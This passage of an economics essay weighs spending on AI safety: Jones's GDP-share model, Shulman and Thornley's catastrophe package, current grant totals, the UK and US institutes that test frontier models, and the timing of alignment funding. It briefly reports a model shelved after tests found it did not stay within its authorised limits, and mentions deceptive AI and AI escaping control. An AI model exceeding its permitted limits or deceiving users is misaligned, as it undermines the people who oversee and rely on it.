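| 1 per cent | 10 per cent | 7.2 | 15.8 | 12.5 |

Large spending is still justified for anyone who thinks the existential risk over the coming decade is 5 per cent and that money is moderately effective. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of this risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question, but those estimates are not limited to the next ten years. Concern for future people also matters more after the correction. If the risk is 1 per cent, counting one future generation raises the corrected amount from zero to about 5 per cent of GDP.

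In a rough recalculation of the random runs, using Jones's original ranges, the best amount to spend is above zero in only about 15 per cent of runs. The average falls from 8.1 per cent of GDP to a little under half of 1 per cent, which would still be well over $100 billion a year.

### The first ten billion dollars

Nobody has evidence about what spending a full year of American GDP, about $31 trillion, on AI safety would achieve. Jones's guess of one half matters because it also determines the estimated effect of small budgets. In his main case, the first $10 billion lowers the risk of extinction by only about one in 900,000. With 340 million Americans and each life valued at $10 million, that reduction is worth about $3.8 billion, which is less than the spending costs.

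The curve probably understates what small budgets can achieve, because it makes the first dollar only slightly more effective than the average dollar in the first year's GDP. Funders usually try to pay for the most promising work first. If they can identify it even moderately well, the first few billion dollars could achieve many times more than the curve implies, and later money much less. Spending $10 billion could then be worthwhile for a country even if spending $300 billion would not be.

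The curve also starts from zero spending on safety by anyone. AI companies already do some of this work, since a dangerous product would hurt their business, so the benefit of public spending is only what it adds to theirs. Jones told Gilson that companies may still do too little because each can reason that if it slowed down alone, its rivals would carry on and the danger would remain. He has suggested taxing the chips that run AI systems to pay for safety research.

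### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones supports his large numbers by comparing AI risk with the pandemic. Covid-19 killed 1.3 million Americans, and he puts the risk of death at about 0.3 per cent. People and governments cut back economic activity in response, which cost the United States nearly 4 per cent of GDP. He argues that if the country accepted that cost in response to a 0.3 per cent risk, it might reasonably pay as much to reduce a risk from AI that many experts think is at least as large.

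Jones acknowledges that the comparison has many limitations. The pandemic was fairly short, and there is little reason to think that 4 per cent was the right amount. Losing 4 per cent of GDP in one year is also much less than losing 4 per cent every year for a decade, which adds up to 40 per cent of a year's GDP. Finally, the 0.3 per cent is a poor measure of the precautions' benefit, because it counts the people who died despite them rather than the additional deaths they prevented.

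In an earlier paper, Jones and two colleagues estimated that Americans would have given up 28 per cent of GDP to avoid the Covid-19 pandemic, assuming a death rate of 0.44 per cent. By March 2021 the American government had committed about $20 billion to vaccines, roughly 0.1 per cent of GDP. Avoiding a harm can therefore be worth far more than an effective response costs. For AI, willingness to pay is the easier half of the calculation. The comparison with Covid-19 does not help with the other half, because nobody knows of an equivalent to the vaccines.

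### A single decision for ten years

Jones's planner chooses one share of income and spends it for the whole period. The planner never learns whether the risk is real or which research works, and cannot stop spending early or increase it. Leaving out learning and adjustment biases the result in both directions.

It makes small early budgets look worse than they are. Averaged over Jones's ranges, and with consistent units, the first dollar returns only about 50 cents. A planner who had to commit now would spend nothing, even though spending is worthwhile in about 15 per cent of the runs. As with the pilot and synthetic fuels, a small research programme that could show whether larger spending is worthwhile may still be a good investment.

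The omission also makes large fixed budgets look better than they are. A country that has promised 8 per cent of GDP for a decade will keep paying even after evidence suggests that the danger is small or the research is ineffective. The average of the best spending amounts across the runs is also a poor guide, because each amount is right only for a planner who already knows that run's inputs.

Safety research may give less clear results than the vaccine trials did, because it is much harder to show that a method will work on systems that don't exist yet. The model also assumes that spending never raises the risk, although some year 2000 repairs introduced new faults.

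The planner also cannot slow the technology down, since Jones takes the development of AI as given. *The AI Dilemma*, an essay that extends one of his earlier models, adds the option of pausing deployment to work on safety. A pause could replace some of the spending if it cost little, but a very high cost would strengthen the case for research.

### Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package

A simpler calculation reaches a similar conclusion without a model of the whole economy. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, consider a package of American measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They put the chance that one of these three threats causes such a catastrophe within a decade at about 1.85 per cent, based on estimates by the philosopher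 Toby Ord.

They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower that chance by at least 0.1 percentage points. Each American would have at least a 5/9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe, so the reduction would save about 181,500 American lives on average. They value each life at $7 million, treat every benefit as coming at the end of the decade, and discount at 7 per cent a year, which gives a total benefit of $646 billion. Americans alive today would receive about 80 per cent of this. If the reduction is instead 0.5 points, which they think more likely, and they use $11.8 million a life and a 3 per cent discount rate, the benefit is about $8 trillion, over 20 times the cost.

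The result depends on the assumed risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points. To make this figure plausible, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine many worlds that fit what people know about this one, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This explains what the figure means but is not evidence for it. On their cautious valuation, the package breaks even at 0.062 points, so it would nearly break even if the true reduction were half their estimate, but would fall far short if it were a tenth. Per dollar, they assume over 20 times as much risk reduction as Jones does in his main case.

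Combining the three dangers also makes it hard to see how little of the money is for AI. Of the roughly $320 billion in costs they itemise, at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. Most of the rest is for preventing pandemics, and they argue that this spending would be worthwhile even if it only made another pandemic like Covid-19 less likely. The whole package could therefore pass a cost-benefit test even if the AI spending achieved nothing.

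It is better to evaluate the AI spending separately. On the same cautious valuation, $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by more than about one in 65,000.

### Invented probabilities

Critics can fairly object that all these probabilities are guesses. Shulman and Thornley call the estimates for AI the most speculative of the three. They also note that AI researchers' answers in an earlier survey varied implausibly when the questions changed slightly. Drawing millions of values from a range does not help, because the range is also a guess. Jones's average more than doubled when he raised the top of the range from 2 to 10 per cent.

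Shulman and Thornley reply that the estimates need not be accurate as long as the risk exceeds some low value. This argument is much stronger for a small budget than for a large one. To reduce the risk by one in 65,000, the $10 billion would have to remove 0.15 per cent of a risk of 1 per cent, 1.5 per cent of a risk of 0.1 per cent, or 15 per cent of a risk of 0.01 per cent. People whose estimates of the risk differ by a factor of ten could still agree that the first two are achievable. Spending several per cent of GDP does not leave the same room for disagreement, because in the corrected table the best amount can rise from zero to 8 per cent of GDP when the risk rises from 2 to 5 per cent.

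Refusing to guess is no way out either, because, as with any unproven technology, leaving the benefit out treats its probability as zero.

### Pascal's mugging

In *Rules for Robots*, a paper for the free-market think tank Competitive Enterprise Institute, James Broughel warns that cost-benefit analysis becomes difficult with existential risks, because almost any cost can seem worth bearing for a small chance of saving humanity. He tells policymakers to avoid "Pascal's mugging". In this thought experiment, a stranger demands money and promises an enormous reward in return. However unlikely the stranger is to keep the promise, he can name a reward large enough to make paying look right.

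The warning is a serious objection to arguments that count all the people who might ever live. Shulman and Thornley agree that such arguments go too far, since they would justify extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in risk. But neither their calculation nor Jones's main case counts all those people. If only living Americans count, and each life is valued at $10 million, the largest possible loss is about $3.4 quadrillion. A one-in-a-billion chance of preventing that loss is worth about $3.4 million, which would not pay for a large programme. In Jones's model, optimal spending is also zero when the risk is low or the spending is ineffective, whereas Pascal's mugging has no such limit.

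Broughel's other main objection is that preventing one risk can create others, and that delaying a useful technology can lead to deaths. This is harder to answer. He therefore recommends comparing the risks that a policy removes with those it adds, and finding the cheapest way to reach a given level of safety. He is mostly concerned with bans, licences and other rules. The objection applies less to research grants, because they do not stop anyone from using AI, but it would apply to any part of Jones's 1 per cent spent on paying companies to slow down.

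### Cheaper ways to save lives

A programme can pass a cost-benefit test without being the best use of the money. Health officials often judge treatments by the cost of each extra year of healthy life. In the United States, a commonly cited limit is $50,000 per healthy year, which Shulman and Thornley consider out of date. At $100,000 per healthy year, they value a 0.1-point reduction in risk at $412 billion, just above the cost of their package. At $50,000, the same reduction is worth half as much, so the package as a whole must lower the risk by more than about 0.2 points to be worth its cost.

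A donor who counts everyone in the world equally would count at least 5 million lives saved, on average, from lowering the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, at a cost of $80,000 each. If the spending lowered the chance by 0.5 points, each life would cost $16,000. A charity that could reliably save lives for $5,000 each would still do better, although it might not be able to use $400 billion at that price.

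The comparison matters less for a government choosing among its own programmes than for donors, who can give the same dollar to either cause. Many American safety rules cost several million dollars per life saved, and moving money from the least effective of them to a good catastrophe programme could save more lives at no extra cost.

### What funders spend now

Manifund, a website through which donors fund AI safety projects, published the most recent detailed count of grants in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The amounts in the bulletin's table add up to about $566 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. The largest funder, Coefficient Giving, accounts for $409 million of the 2025 total and $1 billion of the 2026 total.

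These totals are approximate. Some grants appear twice because one funder gives money to another. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general. Manifund's $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation is an estimate, and the foundation had not published a list of its grants in this area by 1 November. The table also leaves out government budgets and the AI companies' own safety work.

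The companies' spending on safety is harder to count. *how much of ai labs research is safety* estimates the share of safety work at three leading companies from the titles of their publications, but titles don't show what the work cost. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, concludes from rough staff numbers that investment in safety looks like "a rounding error" compared with spending on making the systems more powerful.

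Jones told Gilson that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". One per cent of American GDP is over $310 billion a year, about 170 times the grants expected in 2026. Even if companies and governments spent ten times as much as the grantmakers, the total would be only about $20 billion. In his slides, Jones also calls a smaller figure, $100 billion, straightforward to justify.

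By contrast, Shulman and Thornley's package allows up to $10 billion for AI over a decade, or $1 billion a year. When they wrote, they estimated that the world was spending less than $100 million a year to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. The grants expected in 2026 exceed their allowance. Shulman and Thornley also expect each further dollar spent on preventing catastrophes to achieve much less than the one before. Their calculation was a good argument for spending more than the world did then, but it is a weak argument for spending far more than funders now plan.

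### How much money the field can use

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in 2025, up from 400 in 2022, which is growth of about 40 per cent a year. If each person could usefully spend $1 million a year, including computing, the field could use $1.1 billion a year. Spending Jones's 1 per cent, or $310 billion, would take 310,000 people. After ten more years of 40 per cent growth, the field would have about 32,000 people, who could use roughly a tenth of that amount.

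At a smaller scale, funders still seem to find more good projects than they can pay for. Manifund describes a new programme that gave $1 million to 33 of 581 applicants, although its reviewers had endorsed 91. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $63 million in its main round for 2026, more than twice the top of its forecast. Its organisers also admitted to confusion and delays, so the number of people who can judge applications may also be a limit.

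A field can use more money without hiring proportionally more people, for example by buying computing power. But a sudden large increase would probably fund much weaker projects. Jones's curve depends only on the total, so it gives the same result whether $100 billion is spent in one year or over ten.

A more practical decision is whether to double the grants expected in 2026, which would cost another $1.85 billion. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious valuation, this is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by more than one in 350,000. On Jones's curve, with a 1 per cent risk, the first $1.85 billion lowers the chance of extinction by only about one in 5 million. The choice depends mainly on which figure is closer to what the next grants would achieve, which neither calculation measures.

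## Public testing of frontier AI: paying for the ability to act later

A government may want to know what the next AI system can do even if it cannot settle how much AI safety is worth. Britain and the United States each fund a public body to find out, at very little cost compared with the shares of GDP that Jones considered. Some of these bodies' work is useful immediately, such as a list of faults for a company to fix. The rest would help the two governments make better decisions later about restrictions, which they may never need.

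### Two institutes and their budgets

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the most powerful AI models before companies release them, studies their risks and develops technical standards. According to DSIT, the science and technology department that funds it, the institute will receive £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, down from £66 million in 2025/26. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for the institute but did not say how many years this would cover (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If spread over four years, it would raise the annual budget by half.

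The American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* reports that it examines unreleased models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and studies whether hostile actors could use AI to develop chemical or biological weapons. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that it received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as in the previous two years. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts this year's funding at $15 million by adding half of a two-year government loan. AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff and, by Transformer's figure, almost six times its funding.

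CAISI has also had an unstable year. The White House removed one director after four days, and the next resigned after about three months. By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence but still had no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

Both institutes kept testing models in 2026, but outsiders know much less about the American results. AISI found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and in Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, which the companies listed in their published documents about the models. Those documents list none from CAISI. CAISI may still have found some, but in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments.

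### The price of being ready

An institute like this works partly as an option. The government pays a small amount each year for trained staff, secure ways of handling companies' secrets and testing experience, all of which it can use if a dangerous model appears. If none appears, much of the money will, in hindsight, have been wasted.

Let k be the institute's annual cost and λ the chance each year that the government suddenly has to judge a dangerous model. Let D be the extra damage if it has to build the institute from nothing at that point. Keeping the institute ready is worthwhile if

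λ × D > k

Suppose λ is 2 per cent and k is £60 million. The institute is then worth keeping if being unprepared would cost more than £3 billion, which is £1 billion for each year of delay if hiring and training take three years. If the government could get the same staff within a year, that single year of delay would have to cost more than £3 billion to justify the institute. A large permanent staff is therefore less valuable if the government has a cheap way to hire quickly, such as a reserve of private experts who agree to help in an emergency.

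### Winter and Bullock's proposal

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to buy far more of this readiness. The authors, who work at the Institute for Law & AI, start from four assumptions:

- There is a real possibility that AI will transform society within ten years, at least as much as the industrial revolution did.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what risks they will bring or how best to manage them.
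- A technology with such important military uses will eventually need some government oversight.
- Building the capacity for that oversight takes years, so governments cannot wait until the systems exist.

They conclude that governments should avoid restrictive rules for now but prepare to write good ones. Each of their main proposals would let a government do something different later.

| Measure | What it would make possible | Main cost or risk |
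|---|---|---|
| Rules requiring companies to publish or report safety information | Basing later rules on facts about current models | Exposing trade secrets |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Hearing about dangers that break no law | Some frivolous lawsuits |
| Testing by public and independent bodies | Judging a model before its release | Scarce experts |
| Security standards for AI companies | Keeping stolen models out of hostile hands | Extra work for companies that comply |
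| Definitions that an agency can update | Changing which models a rule covers without a new law | Weaker democratic control |
| Faster hiring and a reserve of experts | Responding quickly in an emergency | Higher pay |

Most of these measures would cost companies little. Winter and Bullock estimate that an abandoned American reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The public would bear most of the cost through taxes, but Winter and Bullock think governments should hardly worry about that.

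In a version of the essay dated 20 April 2026, they say that governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on keeping their options open. They argue that a 5 per cent chance of "some positive impact" would justify the cost "a thousand times over in expectation", even if there is a 95 per cent chance that the money is wasted. Clark quotes a more restrained wording in *Import AI 456*, with "an extraordinary amount" instead of "an almost unlimited amount".

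### A thousandfold return from a 5 per cent chance

A 95 per cent chance of failure is no objection by itself, as the pilot that failed four times in five showed. If a measure costs C and has a 5 per cent chance of producing a benefit B, its expected benefit is 0.05 × B. It breaks even if B is 20 times C. A thousandfold return requires much more:

0.05 × B = 1,000 × C, so B = 20,000 × C

In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Watney estimates that a CAISI able to carry out the government's own AI plan would cost about $84 million a year, or $840 million over ten years. Watney is head of public policy at Coefficient Giving, Transformer's main funder. For a thousandfold return on the ten-year cost, a success would have to be worth $16.8 trillion, more than half of annual US GDP.

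A success could be worth that much if it lowered the chance of human extinction by about half a percentage point, with all American lives together again valued at $3.4 quadrillion. That matches the larger of the two reductions in catastrophic risk that Shulman and Thornley considered for their whole $400 billion package.

"Some positive impact" could be far smaller. If success lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million, it would be worth $3.4 billion. A 5 per cent chance of that is worth $170 million, a fifth of the institute's cost. A 5 per cent chance of success could therefore be worth a thousand times the cost or less than the cost, depending on how much success would reduce the risk. Winter and Bullock rely on the importance of the whole transition to AI, but the calculation should use the difference that a particular measure would make to it.

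The break-even point is much easier to reach. A success worth $1.7 billion for each year of Watney's budget would be enough, and preventing one very large cyberattack might be worth that. This supports funding a capable institute, but not giving it an almost unlimited budget, because further spending usually achieves less. Suppose each doubling of a £60 million budget adds benefits worth £1 billion a year. The first doubling costs £60 million and returns nearly 17 times as much. The fifth costs £960 million and barely pays for itself, and the sixth loses money, so the right budget is about £1.9 billion.

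The claim also leaves out the chance of doing harm. Let h be the chance that a measure makes things worse, and H the size of that harm. The measure is worth

0.05 × B − h × H − C

If H is as large as B, a 4 per cent chance of harm cancels four-fifths of the expected benefit, and a chance above 5 per cent makes the measure harmful on average even if it is free. Higher stakes don't change this, because they raise both B and H. For example, a test could wrongly reassure ministers, or a security failure at the institute could expose a company's secrets. Winter and Bullock limit their advice to measures that seem likely to do more good than harm, but the main task is then to show that a measure meets this condition, which can't be done by pointing to the huge stakes.

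Finally, a return above the cost does not justify the spending if the money could achieve more elsewhere. The British package that gives AISI £120 million also includes £165 million for biosecurity and £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The supply of experts is a more serious constraint than money. When AISI hires an expert from a company's safety team, the country loses the work that person was doing there, and the institute's budget does not include that loss.

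### Decisions that test results could change

Information has no value if it can't change a decision, so an appraisal should begin by listing the decisions that test results could change. A company that sees a bad result could fix the model, delay its release or offer it only to selected customers. A government could restrict the model or warn hospitals and power companies. Legislators could use a series of results to decide whether voluntary testing is enough.

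OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The tests changed the decision even though delay was presumably expensive. But OpenAI ran them itself, and if companies already find serious faults and act on them, a public institute is useful only for the faults they miss or ignore.

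The record of the public institutes is less clear. In June 2026 the Commerce Department temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. CAISI seems to have tested the models days before they went offline, and its director reportedly received a briefing on their capabilities. But Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle among presidential advisers and business leaders, in which the evaluations seem to have had little influence. It also describes CAISI as only peripherally involved when the government delayed and then approved GPT-5.6. If this account is right, the tests had little value for either decision, regardless of their quality.

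AISI has no power to regulate either, but its findings reached the companies. They probably fixed some of the vulnerabilities before release, though listing a fault does not prove they fixed it. AISI's chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, so ministers are likely to hear about an alarming result.

A small calculation shows how much this influence matters. Suppose a new model has a 10 per cent chance of a serious fault, and the company's own tests catch 80 per cent of such faults. That leaves a 2 per cent chance of an undetected fault, and the institute catches half of those. If somebody acts on the warning with probability a, and acting prevents £10 billion of harm, the institute's tests are worth

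0.02 × 0.5 × a × £10 billion = a × £100 million per model

With four models a year, an institute costing £60 million a year pays for itself if a is above 15 per cent. If nobody acts on its warnings (a = 0), its value is zero. Suppose the institute also wrongly warns about one model in 20, and acting on such a warning costs £500 million in delay. The tests are then worth a × £75 million per model, and the threshold for a rises to 20 per cent.

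More money would help CAISI find more faults, but it would not by itself make anyone act on them. A bill from Representative Jay Obernolte would write the centre into law and give it $20 million a year, although FedScoop reports that he told a House committee hearing it needs closer to $100 million. A broader draft bill would have CAISI license private auditors and require the leading AI companies to use one, but the companies would not have to follow the auditors' recommendations.

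Publishing results again might be a cheaper way to increase CAISI's influence, since customers, insurers and legislators could then act on them. Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. Some findings would have to stay secret because they would help attackers, but the centre could still disclose that a model had failed a test.

The institute also has to provide something that companies cannot buy. Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if companies set up their own evaluations or hire outsiders. One answer is that a government tester is more independent, because a company can limit a private evaluator's access or stop using that evaluator. But CAISI's agreements are also voluntary, so a company could in principle withdraw after a bad result.

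The tests may be poor. AI agents carry out many steps without supervision, and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor points out that a test which checks only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake along the way. If such tests catch only a tenth of the faults that companies miss, the value in the example falls from £100 million to £20 million per model, before accounting for false alarms. Testing four models a year could then justify the £60 million only if somebody acted on at least three-quarters of the warnings.

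### The case for waiting to regulate

Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thinks governments should mostly wait before regulating AI, even though he expects it to become very powerful. In an interview with Robert Wiblin in September 2025, he put the chance of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, at 80 to 90 per cent within 20 years. He worries that early rules will be hard to undo and could address the wrong problem. For instance, a government might concentrate on AI escaping human control when the greater danger turns out to be a few companies with too much power.

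Winter and Bullock give an example of a rule that would soon have become outdated. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek had a leading model whose base model had apparently cost less than $6 million for its final training run. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, but a $100 million cutoff would still have missed a model worth monitoring, and changing the cutoff would have required a new law.

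This argument, like the OECD's forest example, relies on quasi-option value. Suppose a rule has a 40 per cent chance of suiting the technology. It would be worth 100 if it did, and would otherwise do 50 of damage before being repealed. Adopting it now has an expected value of 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 50 = 10. Waiting until officials know whether it fits has an expected value of 0.4 × 100 = 40, less any harm in the meantime. The government should wait unless that harm exceeds 30.

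But waiting is worth 40 only if someone learns whether the rule fits. If nobody does, the government will face the same gamble later, still worth 10, and the delay will have done harm. A testing institute that costs 5 and finds out whether the rule fits raises the value from 10 to 35, before subtracting the harm from the delay. Ball's argument for postponing rules can therefore also support paying for tests now.

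Regulators can learn some of what they need to know by waiting. Ball wonders whether AI companies will come to resemble utilities or Standard Oil, the old American oil monopoly. That will become clear over time without an institute, as the price of oil did. Whether an unreleased model can help someone make a weapon is closer to Pindyck's technical uncertainty, because officials will find out in time only if someone tests the model.

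Ball accepts that governments can do "small things now". He opposed SB 1047 but supported its successor, SB 53, which mainly requires companies to publish information about how they manage severe risks. Winter and Bullock hold a similar view on this point. They differ from Ball more on scale, and on whether new institutions are as harmless as they look. Ball fears that governments will regulate through the wrong bodies, including ones that AI companies come to control. An institute can also commit a government to one approach. Staff who have spent years testing models may prefer rules about models, even if regulating the companies that make them would be better.

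The argument for waiting applies to deregulation as well. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on states enforcing most of their AI laws, but the Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so a mistaken ban could have taken a long time to repeal. Winter and Bullock recommend overriding state laws only after the federal government has decided what, if anything, should replace them.

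### How much time a warning buys

Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan raise a different objection in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, arguing that governments should put resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, ahead of attempts to keep dangerous AI out of people's hands. They think such attempts delay access by a few months at most, because freely available models soon catch up with the best ones. Governments that wanted a longer delay would need increasingly intrusive powers over what companies and researchers may publish.

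They rate voluntary tests before release as a fairly mild intervention and think that, done well, these could give defenders more time. But their argument limits the value of a test result, which depends on what people do in those few months.

Suppose a test shows that a new model can break into the computers of 1,000 hospitals, and that equally capable models will be freely available three months later. If engineers can protect 100 hospitals a month, the warning gives them time to protect 300. They could protect 600 if the government paid for twice as many engineers, but with no engineers the warning would protect none. A country with good tests and weak defences should probably spend its next pound on defences, while one with many engineers and no warning should spend it on tests.

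Website owners already need to make repairs quickly. On 22 October 2026, governments and companies shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Owners who could repair their sites quickly gained the most from the discovery.

Resilience also depends on competent government. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that it requires many agencies to work together, which the American government does badly. Some of Winter and Bullock's proposals, such as better hiring and better sharing of information between agencies, would help agencies work together even if AI progress slowed.

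### Whether capacity invites intervention

Giving officials more power to act may also lead them to act when they should not. Winter and Bullock respond that their measures mostly gather information and that elected politicians can oversee them. Bullock (2026) concedes that he cannot rule out abuse. Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, supports all their recommendations but is less sure that the powers would stay mild. He notes that a motivated government can often turn an authority into something far more forceful than its drafters imagined.

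The earlier condition for keeping an institute ready can include this risk. Let r be the increase in the yearly chance of a needless intervention, and M its cost. The institute is worthwhile if

λ × D > k + r × M

If the chance of needing readiness is 2 per cent a year and £5 billion is at stake, readiness is worth £100 million a year, £40 million more than it costs. If needlessly banning a useful model would cost £4 billion, a rise of one percentage point in the yearly chance of such a ban would cancel that gain.

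But r could also be negative. Winter and Bullock argue that an unprepared government is likely to regulate harshly and badly when alarmed. The restrictions on Anthropic are some evidence for this, since the government intervened even though its testing body, CAISI, was small and had little say. One case cannot show that a stronger CAISI would have led to a better decision, but it suggests that governments already have forceful powers and lack a reliable way to decide when to use them.

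It makes sense to value testing and legal powers separately, because a government can pay for tests without giving the testers authority to stop a release. Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals, partly because they think the American government has been misusing existing ones to punish Anthropic over a contract dispute. Testers without authority, however, depend on others to act on their findings, which brings back the problem of influence.

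### A Green Book case for AISI

A British appraisal would begin with an objective such as "ministers and companies learn of severe risks in time to reduce them". An objective like "test every leading model" would count tests whether or not anyone used the results. The options could then include:

- no public institute, with the government relying on companies' tests and paying private evaluators when necessary
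- a small permanent staff with a reserve of outside experts
- AISI at its planned £60 million a year
- AISI with the additional £120 million
- a smaller AISI, with the savings spent on protecting hospitals and other services

The additional money needs its own comparison of costs and benefits, because the first £60 million may pay for the only team able to test certain dangers, while the extra funding may pay for more tests of the same kind. Each task in the announcement, such as developing technical standards, should improve a decision that somebody has to make.

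The counterfactual also depends on what CAISI, the American testing body, would publish. If its results were as good as AISI's, Britain could get much of the information free, but in 2026 it could not count on that. When AISI finds a fault in an American model, users everywhere benefit, although the Green Book normally counts only benefits to UK residents.

Nobody can credibly put a money value on all the benefits, so the case would need a switching value. Four years at £60 million have a present value of about £228 million. At £2 million a life, the institute would have to save an average of 114 British lives over that time if it had no other benefits. A one-in-1,000 chance of preventing a disaster that would kill 114,000 people would be enough. Officials also have to correct for optimism. If costs turn out a quarter higher than planned and benefits half as large as estimated, that estimate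 would need to be at least £570 million.

The institute may prevent no disasters in most years, so the appraisal should separately list the rare cases in which it might prevent one, with the probability of each and the reason to think a test would change the outcome.

It should also say when to shrink the institute, since governments often carry on with programmes after bad news. One condition could be that AI progress stalls, as Winter and Bullock accept that most of their measures would then become redundant. Others could be that private evaluators keep finding the same faults as early as the institute does, or that two years pass without any of its findings changing a decision.

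To apply these conditions, AISI would have to record before each test which decision the result could change. After the test, it would have to record whether the company already knew about any fault it found, and what the company did about it. This record could be confidential, provided someone outside the institute checked it.

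## Alignment research: paying now or waiting for the systems to arrive

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend. Some researchers train existing models to stop deceiving their users, and others look for ways to check systems whose work is too difficult for people to judge. Many funders worry most about systems that do not exist yet. They can pay for research now and risk it being about the wrong kind of system, or keep the money and risk spending it too late.

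### One funder and one fortune

In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) imagine a single funder who controls all the money set aside for reducing AI risk. The funder does not know when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, and wants to maximise the chance that it goes well. AGI is AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can.

Each year the funder can pay for research, pay for influence over the people developing AI, or save. Let M be the funder's money and R the stock of useful research, and let x and y be the year's spending on research and influence. Then M and R change each year by

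M′ = rM − x − y

R′ = x^η × R^α − λR

Savings grow at a rate r, which starts at 20 per cent a year and falls to 8.5 per cent. Cook and Corlouer set η, which determines diminishing returns, at 0.3, so doubling a year's spending produces only 23 per cent more research. If α is positive, existing research makes new research cheaper, but they could not tell whether it is and set it at zero. Research loses about 3 per cent of its value a year (λ). Influence loses half its value in under three years and becomes more expensive as other groups compete for it.

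Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is, S. If AGI arrives at that point, the chance of success is

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

This is an S-shaped curve. S₀ is the preparedness that gives an even chance of success, and l sets how steep the curve is. Extra preparedness achieves very little when success is almost hopeless or almost certain, and most in between. The funder chooses the spending that maximises

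∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−δt) dt

where p(t) is the likelihood that AGI arrives at time t. The discount rate δ is 2 per cent a year, mainly to allow for other catastrophes that would make the work irrelevant.

### How the answer changes with the arrival date

The table shows roughly what share of its capital the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030. The dates are those by which AGI has an even chance of arriving. In the easy, medium and hard cases, the chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022 was 25, 10 and 4 per cent.

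| Difficulty | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25 per cent | 18 per cent | 15 per cent |
| Medium | 30 per cent | 12 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Hard | 35 per cent | 6 to 8 per cent | 5 to 9 per cent |

The last row contains ranges because the essay gives different figures in different places. Actual spending at the time was at most 3 per cent a year.

Later arrival of AGI favours saving because the money has longer to grow. The effect is largest when the problem is hard. A funder with eight years has to spend quickly to reach the steep part of the curve, while one with 28 years can let its money grow first. The first column roughly matches the position of a funder in 2026 who expects AGI in 2034.

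Following the best spending schedule instead of spending a constant 4 per cent a year improves the result by 39 per cent in the medium case with early arrival, but by less than 2 per cent in the hard case with late arrival. The schedule therefore matters much less to a funder who expects a long wait.

The high rates depend on about 40 inputs that nobody has measured, and Cook admits that he sometimes spent no more than five minutes estimating one. When he drew most of them at random, the best constant rate was 4 to 6 per cent. In a rival model, *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the recommended rate never exceeds 5 per cent, even if AGI arrives early. The two models support spending somewhat more than funders did in 2022, but not any particular high rate.

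The assumed growth of savings was also optimistic. More than half of the $32 billion used in the estimate belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed within three weeks of the essay's publication.

Donors still disagree about this. The philosopher Will MacAskill recently argued that large donors should mostly invest until AI begins to improve itself rapidly. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (Carol N, 2026) reports that a draft of his argument had a large donor giving away about 5 per cent of its budget before the end of 2029. Carol N recommends 30 to 50 per cent, partly on the grounds that other donors' money will grow faster than investments in AI. That growth matters because returns diminish. With η at 0.3, a tenfold rise in total yearly spending cuts what one more dollar achieves by 80 per cent, so saved money has to grow fivefold to achieve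 as much as it would if spent now.

### What early money buys

Research takes time because one experiment often depends on the result of another, and new researchers need training before they can do useful work. On Cook and Corlouer's figures, spending $100 million in a single year produces 100^0.3, or about 4, units of research, while spending $10 million a year for ten years produces 20. Ageing lowers that to about 17.5, still far more than the 5 units the funder would get by investing the $100 million at 8.5 per cent for ten years and then spending it all in one year.

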